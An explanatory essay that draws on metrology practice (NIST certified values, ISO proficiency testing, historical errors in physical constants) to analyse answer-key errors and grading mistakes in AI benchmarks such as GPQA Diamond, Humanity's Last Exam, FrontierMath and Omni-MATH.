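The International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of the vocabulary (OIML, 2012) defines measurement uncertainty as a number describing the spread of values that could be attributed to a quantity, given the information used. Laboratories often express it as a standard uncertainty, *u*, which works like a standard deviation. They usually double it to get a range that they believe contains the true value with about 95% confidence. NIST gives the serum's value as 3.06 ± 0.11, a range of 2.95 to 3.17. Beauchamp and colleagues caution that the other 5% often includes values much further out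 than a bell curve would predict.

### Three ways to assign a value

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the main rules for producers of reference materials. ISO 17034 covers the producers' competence. *Reference materials* (ISO 33405, 2024), which replaced ISO Guide 35, covers how they test a material and assign its value.

In the first approach, one laboratory uses one reference procedure, a method that researchers have studied well enough to understand its errors. The best of these methods don't need a known sample of the same substance. Coulometry, for instance, measures the amount of a substance by counting the electrons that a reaction consumes. But NIST doesn't rely on even its best methods alone. Beauchamp and colleagues call the belief that some methods are irrefutably accurate "an unrealistically trusting viewpoint". Staff have to evaluate every potentially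 significant source of uncertainty and confirm the result independently. They decide beforehand how closely the two results must agree, so that they can't see a discrepancy and then decide it was small enough.

The second approach combines two or more methods, in one laboratory or several. NIST certified the sodium in another serum by measuring the light the sample gave off in a hot plasma and, separately, the voltage at an electrode that responds to sodium. It certified the sizes of tiny glass beads from how they scattered laser light and how they disturbed an electric current, and then measured several thousand beads under an electron microscope. A fault in the laser is unlikely to produce the same error in the electrical measurement, so agreement between the two is good evidence that the sizes are right.

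The third approach uses a network of competent laboratories that all follow the same procedure. ISO describes it for quantities that the procedure itself defines. The Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel, for example, is whatever a standard indentation test gives. Laboratories can carry out this test badly, but the method itself can't be biased, because its result defines the correct value. An exam question about what a particular guideline recommends is similar, and reviewers can settle it by reading the guideline. A question about what causes stomach ulcers is different, because the whole profession can read the same textbook and be wrong.

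Beauchamp and colleagues say that independent methods seldom need to differ completely, as long as they differ in the steps most likely to cause errors. Suppose two laboratories measure a pesticide in soil with different instruments, but both first extract it with a solvent that leaves a third of it behind. Their results will agree, and both will be a third too low. Two mathematicians can likewise agree on a wrong answer if they calculate it differently but both accept the author's mistaken reading of the problem.

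For a set of 96 DNA sequences, NIST used a procedure much like the review of an answer key. Two analysts independently examined the sequencing data. Where their results conflicted, NIST ran two further sequencing experiments on two different kinds of machine, rather than asking a senior colleague to choose between them.

### Adding up the uncertainty

The value on a certificate has to hold for the bottle that a customer opens, perhaps years later, as well as for the bottles that the producer measured. The standard uncertainty therefore has three main parts:

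*u* = √(*u*²(characterisation) + *u*²(between units) + *u*²(stability))

The first part of a certified value's uncertainty comes from characterisation, which means measuring the material to assign its value. The second part covers differences between bottles, and the third covers changes during storage. Producers add another term if the material may change during transport.

Suppose a batch of flour contains 50.0 micrograms of lead per kilogram. If the three parts of the uncertainty are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.64 + 0.36 + 0.25), or about 1.12. Doubling it gives a certified value of 50.0 ± 2.2. If the producer pays to halve the first part to 0.4, the range shrinks only to ± 1.8, because the differences between bottles and the aging of the flour still contribute as much as before. Some of that money would be better spent on mixing the flour, so that the bottles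 differ less.

### Certified values, lesser values and expiry dates

NIST certifies a value only if its staff believe that it meets six criteria. The first three require a clearly defined property and a material that is sufficiently uniform and stable. If any of these is missing, NIST gives no value. The other three are accuracy, traceability and adequate documentation. If the first three criteria are met but any of the other three is not, NIST may publish a non-certified value, but it must not imply that this is the true value.

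NIST summarises a certified value as one for which it has investigated or accounted for all known or suspected sources of bias. From 1987 to 2020, it called non-certified values "Reference Values" if they came with an incomplete estimate of uncertainty and "Information Values" if they came with none. "Reference Value" therefore meant a grade below certified, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2021) have since updated the 2020 definitions.

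Non-certified values need more explanation than certified ones because users need to know which procedure produced them and what their uncertainty covers. Users of a certified sodium value don't have to know how NIST measured it, since any valid method should give the same result. Benchmark developers could likewise publish the most detail about the answers they are least sure of.

Most exam answers aren't quantities with a range around them. The closest equivalent is an identity, such as the species of a plant sample, which NIST has certified as *Ginkgo biloba* from its DNA. NIST uses three levels for identities:

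| Level | Evidence | Can NIST certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | Enough evidence, with no unresolved ambiguity or contradiction | Yes |
| Confident | Enough evidence, but some ambiguities that staff can explain and not fully resolve | No |
| No confidence | Not enough evidence to trust the identity | No |

These levels are expert judgments, not calculated probabilities, so NIST depends on specialists to decide how much evidence is enough. But if nobody can explain a contradiction, the identity gets no confidence, however many experts favour it. The Korean biology question, with its population of −10 animals, would have failed this test. The rules for qualitative properties are fairly new. ISO has a separate standard, 33406, for materials with qualitative values, and JCGM (2023) gave these properties their own chapter in a draft of the next vocabulary.

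Most certificates expire, because the material may change over time. NIST sets the expiration date from stability tests and experience with similar materials, and generally stops selling a material three months before it. If new measurements show that the material is still sound, NIST can extend the date. It can also downgrade or withdraw a value. Items in the US medical exam are similarly approved for three years, though the reason there is that medical knowledge may change.

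NIST also investigates when a measurement disagrees with a certificate, without assuming that either is right. Over 19 years, staff repeatedly measured several elements in a batch of powdered oyster tissue, and five results, four for aluminium and one for cobalt, did not match the certified values. A steady drift would have suggested a problem with the material, but the discrepancies came and went erratically, and chemically similar elements did not drift together. The staff concluded that the measurements were probably wrong.

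### When the participants supply the answer

Laboratories also take exams of their own. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value, which serves as the key. The usual score is

*z* = (result − assigned value) / *σ*

where *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and a score beyond 3 calls for action.

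Under ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), the organiser can take the assigned value from a certified reference material, a single laboratory, a group of expert laboratories or the participants. Using participants' results is cheap and works even if no certified material exists. The organiser then typically uses the median or another statistic that a few extreme results can't shift much. The International Association of Geoanalysts (2020), which since 1996 has run a scheme for laboratories that analyse rocks, also uses the mode, the most common value. The mode helps if two methods produce two clusters of results, because the mean can then fall between them, where no result lies. But the larger cluster isn't necessarily the correct one.

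Laboratories can agree on a value that is badly wrong. They have traditionally estimated the protein in food by measuring its nitrogen with the Kjeldahl method. In 2008 it emerged that suppliers in China had added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. Each gram of melamine registers as more than four grams of protein under this method.

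Suppose an organiser unknowingly sends out milk with 2.6% protein and enough melamine to raise the reading to 3.0%. Nineteen laboratories use the nitrogen method and report about 3.0%, so that becomes the assigned value. The twentieth measures the protein itself and correctly reports 2.6%. If *σ* is 0.1, its score is −4, and the organiser tells it to look for an error even though it is the only laboratory with the right answer. Adding 100 more laboratories that use the nitrogen method would make the consensus look more precise without bringing it closer to 2.6%.

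ISO (2015), the previous edition, advised that assigned values independent of the participants' results generally have advantages. Both editions include a procedure for comparing the assigned value with an independent reference value, a comparison that would have exposed the error here. The current edition also covers expert opinion, and ISO notes that an organiser can use the same procedures to compare experts' judgments with a reference value or a consensus. This carries the same danger as the expert votes in the previous section.

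### How often physicists were too confident

A stated uncertainty is useful only if it realistically reflects how large the error can be. Physicists can check this for constants of nature, because later measurements are often precise enough to show how far off the earlier ones were.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff examined 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958. From each stated uncertainty, they calculated a range that should have contained the true value with 98% probability. The true value was outside that range for 11% of the measurements instead of 2%. Narrower ranges that should have contained it half the time did so 41% of the time.

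The sample is small, and the 11% represents only three measurements. If the stated uncertainties had been right, chance would have produced three or more such misses about one time in 60. The 41% could easily be due to chance. However, Henrion and Fischhoff found the same overconfidence in the recommended values that physicists derive by combining many experiments, and the history of those values is hard to explain by chance.

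In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light. In 1941 he recommended 299,776 ± 4 and thought the value had finally settled. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is within the uncertainty he stated in 1929 but differs from his 1941 recommendation by about four times the stated uncertainty. Several experiments between 1935 and 1941 had agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low.

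A likely reason is that physicists look hard for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value and stop looking when it agrees. Each new experiment then seems to confirm the last one, even if the experimenters work in different places with different equipment. Many physicists now guard against this by hiding the final number from themselves until they have finished the analysis. A reviewer who solves an exam item before seeing its key takes the same precaution.

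Later committees made similar errors. The 1973 recommended value of Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, was wrong by 2.9 times its standard uncertainty. The next set of values, presented in Cohen and Taylor's *Fundamental Physical Constants 1986 Adjustments* (1987), also moved the charge and mass of the electron by 2.6 and 3.1 times their earlier uncertainties. The three errors were related, because the committee had calculated the constants from much of the same data. The newer data did not fit together well either. Cohen and Taylor deleted 13 observations and expanded the uncertainties of their initial adjustment by a factor of 1.89.

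### A second method or another reviewer?

The pyramid question from the 1980 PSAT shows how much a second method can add to an answer key. Repeating the author's subtraction would have confirmed the wrong answer no matter how many reviewers did it, but one person could have seen the right answer by gluing two paper pyramids together.

If a method misleads everyone who uses it on 4% of items, even a very large panel using only that method will leave about one key in 25 wrong. If a second method also fails on 4% of items, but independently of the first, both will fail on only 0.16%, or one item in 625. On most items where only one method fails, the two will give different answers, so the developer will know which items to investigate. More reviewers still help catch slips, but a developer who can add only one more check should usually choose a different method.

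Developers should also record how uncertain each answer is. Suppose a benchmark has 150 items whose keys each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 50 whose keys each have a 10% chance. We should expect 1.5 wrong keys in the first group and 5 in the second, so most of the errors are probably in a quarter of the items. A single error rate for the benchmark, 3.25%, would not show this. The history of the physical constants suggests that the developer's percentages will be too low, so someone should recheck a random sample of items and compare the number of errors with the number predicted.

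Often nobody will have a good basis for a percentage. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, use the history of the speed of light to argue that investigating uncertainty is crucial to measurement even when it doesn't produce a number. The developer of an exam item could record that two people derived the answer by different methods, or that only the author has solved it. A later reviewer would learn more from either note than from the answer alone.

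## How accurate are the keys of expert-written AI benchmarks?

Two experts besides the question's writer tried each question in GPQA. The developers recorded these experts' answers and comments, so a later reviewer can see how much support each keyed answer had.

### Two expert checks for each GPQA question

An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Across the unfiltered collection, the second and third experts gave the writer's answer 65% of the time.

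The remaining 35% includes both bad questions and validators' mistakes. The developers read every response that differed from the key, and in a quarter of them the validator had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those responses as agreement raises the figure from 65% to 74%. Some of the other 26% are probably sound questions too, because two chemists can know different parts of chemistry. But 74% may also be too high, because validators explained their mistakes after seeing the author's answer, and people may give in too easily to an answer that sounds confident.

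GPQA Diamond has a stricter rule. A question qualifies if both experts gave the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the original questions had wrong keys, and that experts gave the keyed answer to 75% of the correctly keyed questions and, by guessing among four options, to 25% of the miskeyed ones. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the observed 65% agreement. Both experts would then match the key on 56% of the correctly keyed questions but only 6% of the miskeyed ones. If the developers kept only the questions where both matched, the share of wrong keys would fall from 20% to 2.7%. If experts instead chose the wrong key on half of the miskeyed questions because they shared the author's mistake, the share would fall only to 10%.

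The second half of the rule seems to apply quite often. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. At least one expert gave the keyed answer to every Diamond question, so if the figure averages both experts, only one expert gave it on about 37% of the questions, or roughly 74 of the 198. Support for those keys comes from the question's author, one expert, and a second expert who conceded afterwards.

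Such a concession can leave a question's errors unfixed, as happened with one of GPQA's physics questions. It asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but states don't have Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a state. The first expert answered incorrectly, called it a careless mistake, and explained that two general conditions would have eliminated the wrong options. The second expert noticed the faulty wording, but the process allowed a revision only after the first expert's comments, so the wording stayed. The developers later acknowledged that the question also had a wrong coefficient. A physicist told them that the keyed option was still recognisable as the right one, which was possible because the other options could be ruled out.

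According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the GPQA Diamond questions, or 16, may be invalid. Land and Bikel's statistical method flagged about 4%, or about eight. Evaluators now have less reason to pay for a full recheck. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reports a top score of 95.45% on GPQA Diamond and no longer runs the benchmark on new models because performance has saturated.

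GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting the salary of the researcher who ran the project. Contributors earned almost $100 an hour on average. The developers' rough breakdown is two hours per question, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by skilled non-experts. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes per question, and they could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

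### Humanity's Last Exam and its critics

Human reviewers saw a question for Humanity's Last Exam only after leading AI models had failed it. In the first round, they rated how well it fitted its field and how difficult it was. A second round selected the best questions. Under the review instructions, a question should have one objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify the author's reasoning in full if this would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

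FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found many of them puzzling. It then investigated the questions using a team of human experts and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects. The margin covers statistical uncertainty, but not the possibility that FutureHouse misread the literature.

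One disputed question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, and the question's author cited the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of drug standards. FutureHouse read the cited chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to single-dose vials, while ampules must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The question's author may have relied on a misleading slide from a presentation on a California government website, which AI research tools also find and repeat.

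Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The key is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that papers on the Earth's composition don't count it as terrestrial matter. An atom of oganesson lasts less than a thousandth of a second, so at almost every moment in 2002 there was none. The item is flawed because the answer depends on what counts as a gas and as terrestrial matter, and changing the key to radon wouldn't fully repair it.

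The case against a third key is weaker. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eat, and the key is nectar. The author said several papers had recorded this, but FutureHouse could not find any. It did find a study of the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects, which turned up aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar. The failure to find a supporting paper doesn't show that the key is wrong. The author's solution is apparently mistaken in saying that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, since people introduced snakeflies there about a century ago, although the insects did not establish themselves. But that mistake doesn't necessarily make the key wrong.

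Phan and colleagues responded with their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of these, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed the entire benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then considered both kinds of evidence and accepted an item only if they had positive reasons to believe that the question and answer were sound. They accepted 668 items.

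If an item had a fault that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

More than 668 of the 2,500 keys (27%) may be right, because the team counted an item as revised even if they changed only the author's solution, which has no effect on scores. The model results allow a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect scoring. After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.04 percentage points on the text-only items with a changed question or answer, and by 9.95 points on all text-only items. Unchanged items can't contribute to the gain, so the changed ones must make up about 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of text-only items. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for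 the remaining two.

Even this 26% includes some questions whose keys were right. In computer science, 95% of the faults the team found in question statements were errors of notation or formatting. In every field the team repaired, the most common fault in the answers was that they were incorrect.

The uncertain items mostly reflect the limits of what the reviewers could check. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because experts in those fields can reproduce each other's results. They were more cautious in other fields, and were undecided about the answers to about two thirds to three quarters of the engineering and humanities items that failed the first check. Among the mathematics items that failed this check, they judged 37% of the answers wrong and were undecided about only about 4%.

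Some of the original keys were plainly wrong. One medical item describes a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. Its original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network of cells in the brainstem. The key was corrected to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Other corrections are easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. One question asks for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the mathematics of the method implies. The new answer is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware could still defend the old one. The question would have been clearer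 if it had specified the theoretical rate or the measured one.

On the items with a changed question or answer, the models matched 8% to 20% of the original keys and 43% to 52% of the new ones. Across all text-only items, scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, and no model overtook another. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, near the bottom of that range, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured it. However, AI models proposed some of the repairs, which may have moved some keys towards answers that models tend to give.

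### Why the error figures differ

The published figures for Humanity's Last Exam range from 15% to 46%, but they measure different things:

| Reviewers | Questions covered | Share | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | 15.4% | Experts disagree with the key |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | Experts disagree with the key |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | At least one expert disagrees |
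| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | 29% | Literature contradicts the answer |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all subjects | About 26% | Question or answer changed |
| Zhai and colleagues | All questions | 46% | Question, answer or solution changed |

Most of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% comes from different rules for flagging a question. The organisers' figure rises to 25% if a single reviewer's objection is enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues describe as close to FutureHouse's method. That is just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. The inclusion of health questions could account for some of the remaining difference.

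Counting the keys that at least one reviewer objects to doesn't give the true error rate, and neither does counting only those that both object to. Suppose that 15% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and that two reviewers independently check every item, each objecting to 70% of the wrong keys and 5% of the correct ones. At least one reviewer will object to 22% of all items, and both will object to only 8%. The 22% is too high because it includes correct keys that a reviewer misjudged, and the 8% is too low because it leaves out wrong keys that only one reviewer noticed. To find the true rate, an organiser has to adjudicate the items on which the reviewers disagree by finding out why one of them objected.

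The studies also applied different standards. A biologist who reads a question may accept the author's reasoning because it sounds familiar, whereas FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers. Checking against papers is stricter for factual questions such as the one about ampules, but less reliable where the literature is divided, because a reviewer can then find a paper that contradicts almost any answer.

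At least one in seven keys in Humanity's Last Exam seem to have had a serious problem or been open to serious doubt, with a higher share in biology and chemistry. To narrow this estimate much further, reviewers would need to publish their verdict on each item, with reasons, as Zhai and colleagues have done for their corrections.

### How an AI filter concentrates wrong keys

If the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep only the questions that AI models fail, wrong keys will make up a larger share of the questions they keep than of those they received, even if the contributors were careful.

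Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, and 5% of them, or 500, have wrong keys. A model matches 80% of the correct keys and 10% of the wrong ones, because it occasionally makes the same mistake as the question's author. The organisers discard every question on which the model matches the key. This leaves 1,900 of the 9,500 correctly keyed questions and 450 of the 500 miskeyed ones, so 19% of the remaining 2,350 questions have wrong keys.

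In general, let *e* be the share of wrong keys among the submissions, *s* the chance that the model matches a sound key, and *w* the chance that it matches a wrong one. The share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

*e*(1 − *w*) / (*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

A better model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound questions and leaves nearly all the miskeyed ones:

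| Sound keys the model matches | Sound questions kept | Miskeyed questions kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 450 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
| 95% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 99% | 95 | 450 | 83% |

The same contributors, taking the same care, would therefore produce a much less accurate benchmark if they tested their questions against a stronger model. Using several models and discarding a question if any of them matches the key has a similar effect, because together they correctly answer more of the sound questions.

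The screen for Humanity's Last Exam let through about 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts, or 18.6%. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models failed 90% of those, then 4.5% of all attempts had wrong keys and passed the screen. That would be 24% (4.5/18.6) of the questions that reached human reviewers. If the reviewers then removed half of the questions with wrong keys and none of the others, about 14% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys. The 5%, the 90% and the reviewers' success rate are guesses, and some contributors may have submitted several versions of one question. But the calculation shows that the audit figures don't require an unusually high error rate among the contributors.

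Flawed items get through in the same way, because models that interpret an ambiguous question differently from its author will usually miss the key. The screen does remove questions whose wrong keys reflect a common misconception. The models have probably learned the misconception too, so they will match the key and the organisers will discard the question. The remaining wrong keys will more often come from slips and misread sources, like the one-hour limit for ampules, and a specialist has a fair chance of noticing these.

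GPQA Diamond's rule has the opposite effect, because it keeps questions on which other experts agree with the question's author. Organisers can use both filters. If the 2,350 questions left by the 80% model went to two experts with the matching rates from the GPQA example, both experts would match the key on about 1,069 of the sound questions and 28 of the miskeyed ones. The share of wrong keys would fall from 19% to about 2.6%, but the organisers would lose about 831 sound questions.

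### Prizes and short reviews

FutureHouse blamed the rewards that Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Both rewards depended on writing questions that the models got wrong. FutureHouse thinks this encouraged trick questions that confused even the question writers and reviewers, and the question about oganesson looks like an example.

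The incentive also affects contributors who don't intend to trick anyone. Suppose a chemist writes 20 questions, one of which contains an unnoticed mistake, and tests them on a model that answers 95% of sound questions correctly. On average, the model will miss about one of the 19 sound questions, but its answer to the flawed question will be marked wrong nine times out of ten. With a prize at stake, the chemist has little reason to check whether the model was right, and so takes its failure as a sign that the question is hard and submits it.

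Paying question writers based on whether other experts reach the same answer would reward clear questions and correct keys. But it would also discourage questions that only the writer can answer, and a frontier benchmark may want such questions.

Better reviews could have compensated for these incentives, but they would have cost more. In five minutes, a reviewer may be able to see that a question is vague but can rarely derive the answer independently, so they will mostly judge whether the author's solution sounds plausible. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, having two experts spend two hours each on all 2,500 questions would cost $1 million, twice the prize fund. Rechecking a random 250 would cost $100,000 and give a fairly good estimate of the error rate, but it would leave most of the wrong keys uncorrected.

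### FrontierMath's corrections

FrontierMath's problems are harder to review because solving one can take a specialist days. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original set. Other mathematicians then checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity, and made sure that nobody had more than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

Besiroglu and colleagues also had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time. In November 2024 they reported that about 1 in 20 problems had errors that needed correcting, and compared this with the error rates of other well-known benchmarks. According to a summary of the benchmark's technical report on the reference website systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess.

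The two wrong answers alone make up 5.7% of the sample, close to the 1 in 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues reported. If the six problems with missing assumptions were separate cases, 8 of the 35, or 23%, were miskeyed or flawed. Because the sample is small, two wrong answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and eight faulty problems with a rate from about 10% to 40%. The early evidence was therefore compatible with a key error rate much higher than 1 in 20.

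For a long time, AI models were little help in finding these errors. In 2024 none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's failure to match a key was no reason to doubt the key. This changed as the models improved. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4, the most difficult part of the benchmark. One had a faulty grading program, and regrading the old responses gave five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 one more correct answer each. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems at the time, so each one was worth about two percentage points.

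Epoch AI then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In May 2026 it announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were valid. Human reviewers still had to check them. A month later, Epoch AI released the corrected version:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
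|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Errors were no more common in the hardest problems than in the others, but they were much harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3. This is probably because a research-level problem may depend on a theorem that turns out not to apply, and correcting the problem can take as much work as writing a new one.

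Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". For example, if an author forgets to say that the solutions to an equation must be positive, the number of solutions may change.

The 42% figure is hard to compare with the audits of Humanity's Last Exam because it counts corrections of any critical error, without distinguishing wrong answers from missing assumptions. It covers every problem in the benchmark, so it has no sampling error, and human reviewers checked the AI's flags before Epoch AI changed anything. But it could be too low, because the human reviewers may have looked less closely at problems the AI did not flag.

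After the correction, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. We should expect similar rankings if the faulty problems lowered all strong models' scores by about the same number of points. A benchmark with many wrong keys can therefore rank models quite well but seriously understate how much mathematics the best of them can do.

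Outsiders can't easily check the new keys either. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI therefore depends mainly on its own reviewers to find any remaining errors.

### When the grader is wrong

A model can also lose points for a correct answer even when the key is right. Many benchmarks ask for short written answers, and a second AI model, often called a judge, decides whether each one is equivalent to the key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems that its developers collected from contest pages and a forum.

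A mathematician on the team read all the problem statements twice. The team then edited 647 of them (14.6%) to produce a new version, Omni-MATH-2. The edits included fixing broken typesetting and adding missing information, and the team did not systematically check the recorded answers, so 14.6% is not the error rate of the answer key.

They also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for simple comparison with a recorded answer. Of these, 115 require a proof, and the key may just be "Yes, proven". Another 54 require an estimate. In the original contests, a close estimate earned partial credit, but a judge that compares it with the exact number marks it wrong. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules but got none.

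The tagged problems also include 61 that had a figure in the original contest, and the figure is often missing from the collection. For 28 of them, GPT-5 responded that more information was needed, and a manual check confirmed this. One judge marked all 28 responses wrong and the other marked 27 wrong, whereas a model that invented the missing measurements would have had a chance of a point.

Ballon and colleagues then compared two judges on the 4,181 untagged problems: Omni-Judge, a model trained for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14 of them, the problem or its key was faulty. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, the answers differed only in how far a fraction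 was simplified.

These mistakes did not affect all models equally. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a score 4 points higher. Switching the judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place, whereas the FrontierMath audit raised every model's score but left the rankings much the same.

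Of the 14 faulty cases, 11 were wrong or incomplete answers and three were badly posed problems. If the other disagreements contained faults at the same rate, there would be about 47 faulty cases in all, or 1% of the untagged problems. The true number is probably higher, because the mathematicians looked only at answers on which the judges disagreed. They would not have seen a correct answer that both judges rejected because the key was wrong.

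One of the incomplete keys is for a problem that asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, all pairs that satisfy *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1). Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reasons. GPT-5 mini, the more reliable judge, marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

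## What does a very high score mean when the key has errors?

A model that gives the true answer to every question loses a point wherever the key is wrong. If 8% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, this model scores 92%. Another model can score 95% on the same benchmark only by giving some wrong answers that match wrong keys.

Let *e* be the key error rate, *a* the share of sound items that a test-taker answers correctly, and *m* the share of faulty items (miskeyed or flawed) on which their answer matches the key. The score is

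*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

If 8% of the keys are faulty (*e* = 0.08), a model that answers 95% of the sound items correctly and matches a quarter of the faulty keys scores 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.25, or 89.4%. Someone who always gives the true answer gets every sound item right (*a* = 1) and matches no faulty keys (*m* = 0), so they score 1 − *e*, or 92%. A test-taker can exceed this score ceiling only by matching faulty keys.

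### What 96% implies about GPQA Diamond

In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 93.7%. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places in an overall ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

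The estimate credited to Epoch AI, that about 8% of Diamond's questions may be invalid, is hard to reconcile with these scores. If all 16 of those questions had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 92%. A score of 96.3% is about 190.7 points, and at most 182 of those can come from the sound questions. The model would therefore have to match at least 8.7 of the 16 wrong keys, or 54%. If it missed 2% of the sound questions, it would have to match 77% of the wrong keys.

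| Key error rate | Score ceiling | Faulty keys matched, if *a* is 100% | Faulty keys matched, if *a* is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | None needed | 13% |
| 4% | 96% | 8% | 56% |
| 6% | 94% | 38% | 70% |
| 8% | 92% | 54% | 77% |
| 12% | 88% | 69% | 84% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the 54%. Someone guessing among four options would match nine or more of 16 wrong keys less than 1% of the time. A model that knows the science should match fewer than a guesser, because it will choose the true answer when it is among the options.

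The most likely explanation is that a good scientist can still choose the keyed answer to many invalid questions. GPQA's question about Kraus operators contained two mistakes, but a physicist could tell which option its author intended. If half of the 16 invalid questions are like that, and the model matches the key on a quarter of the others by chance, it will match 10 of the 16, which is enough to explain the score.

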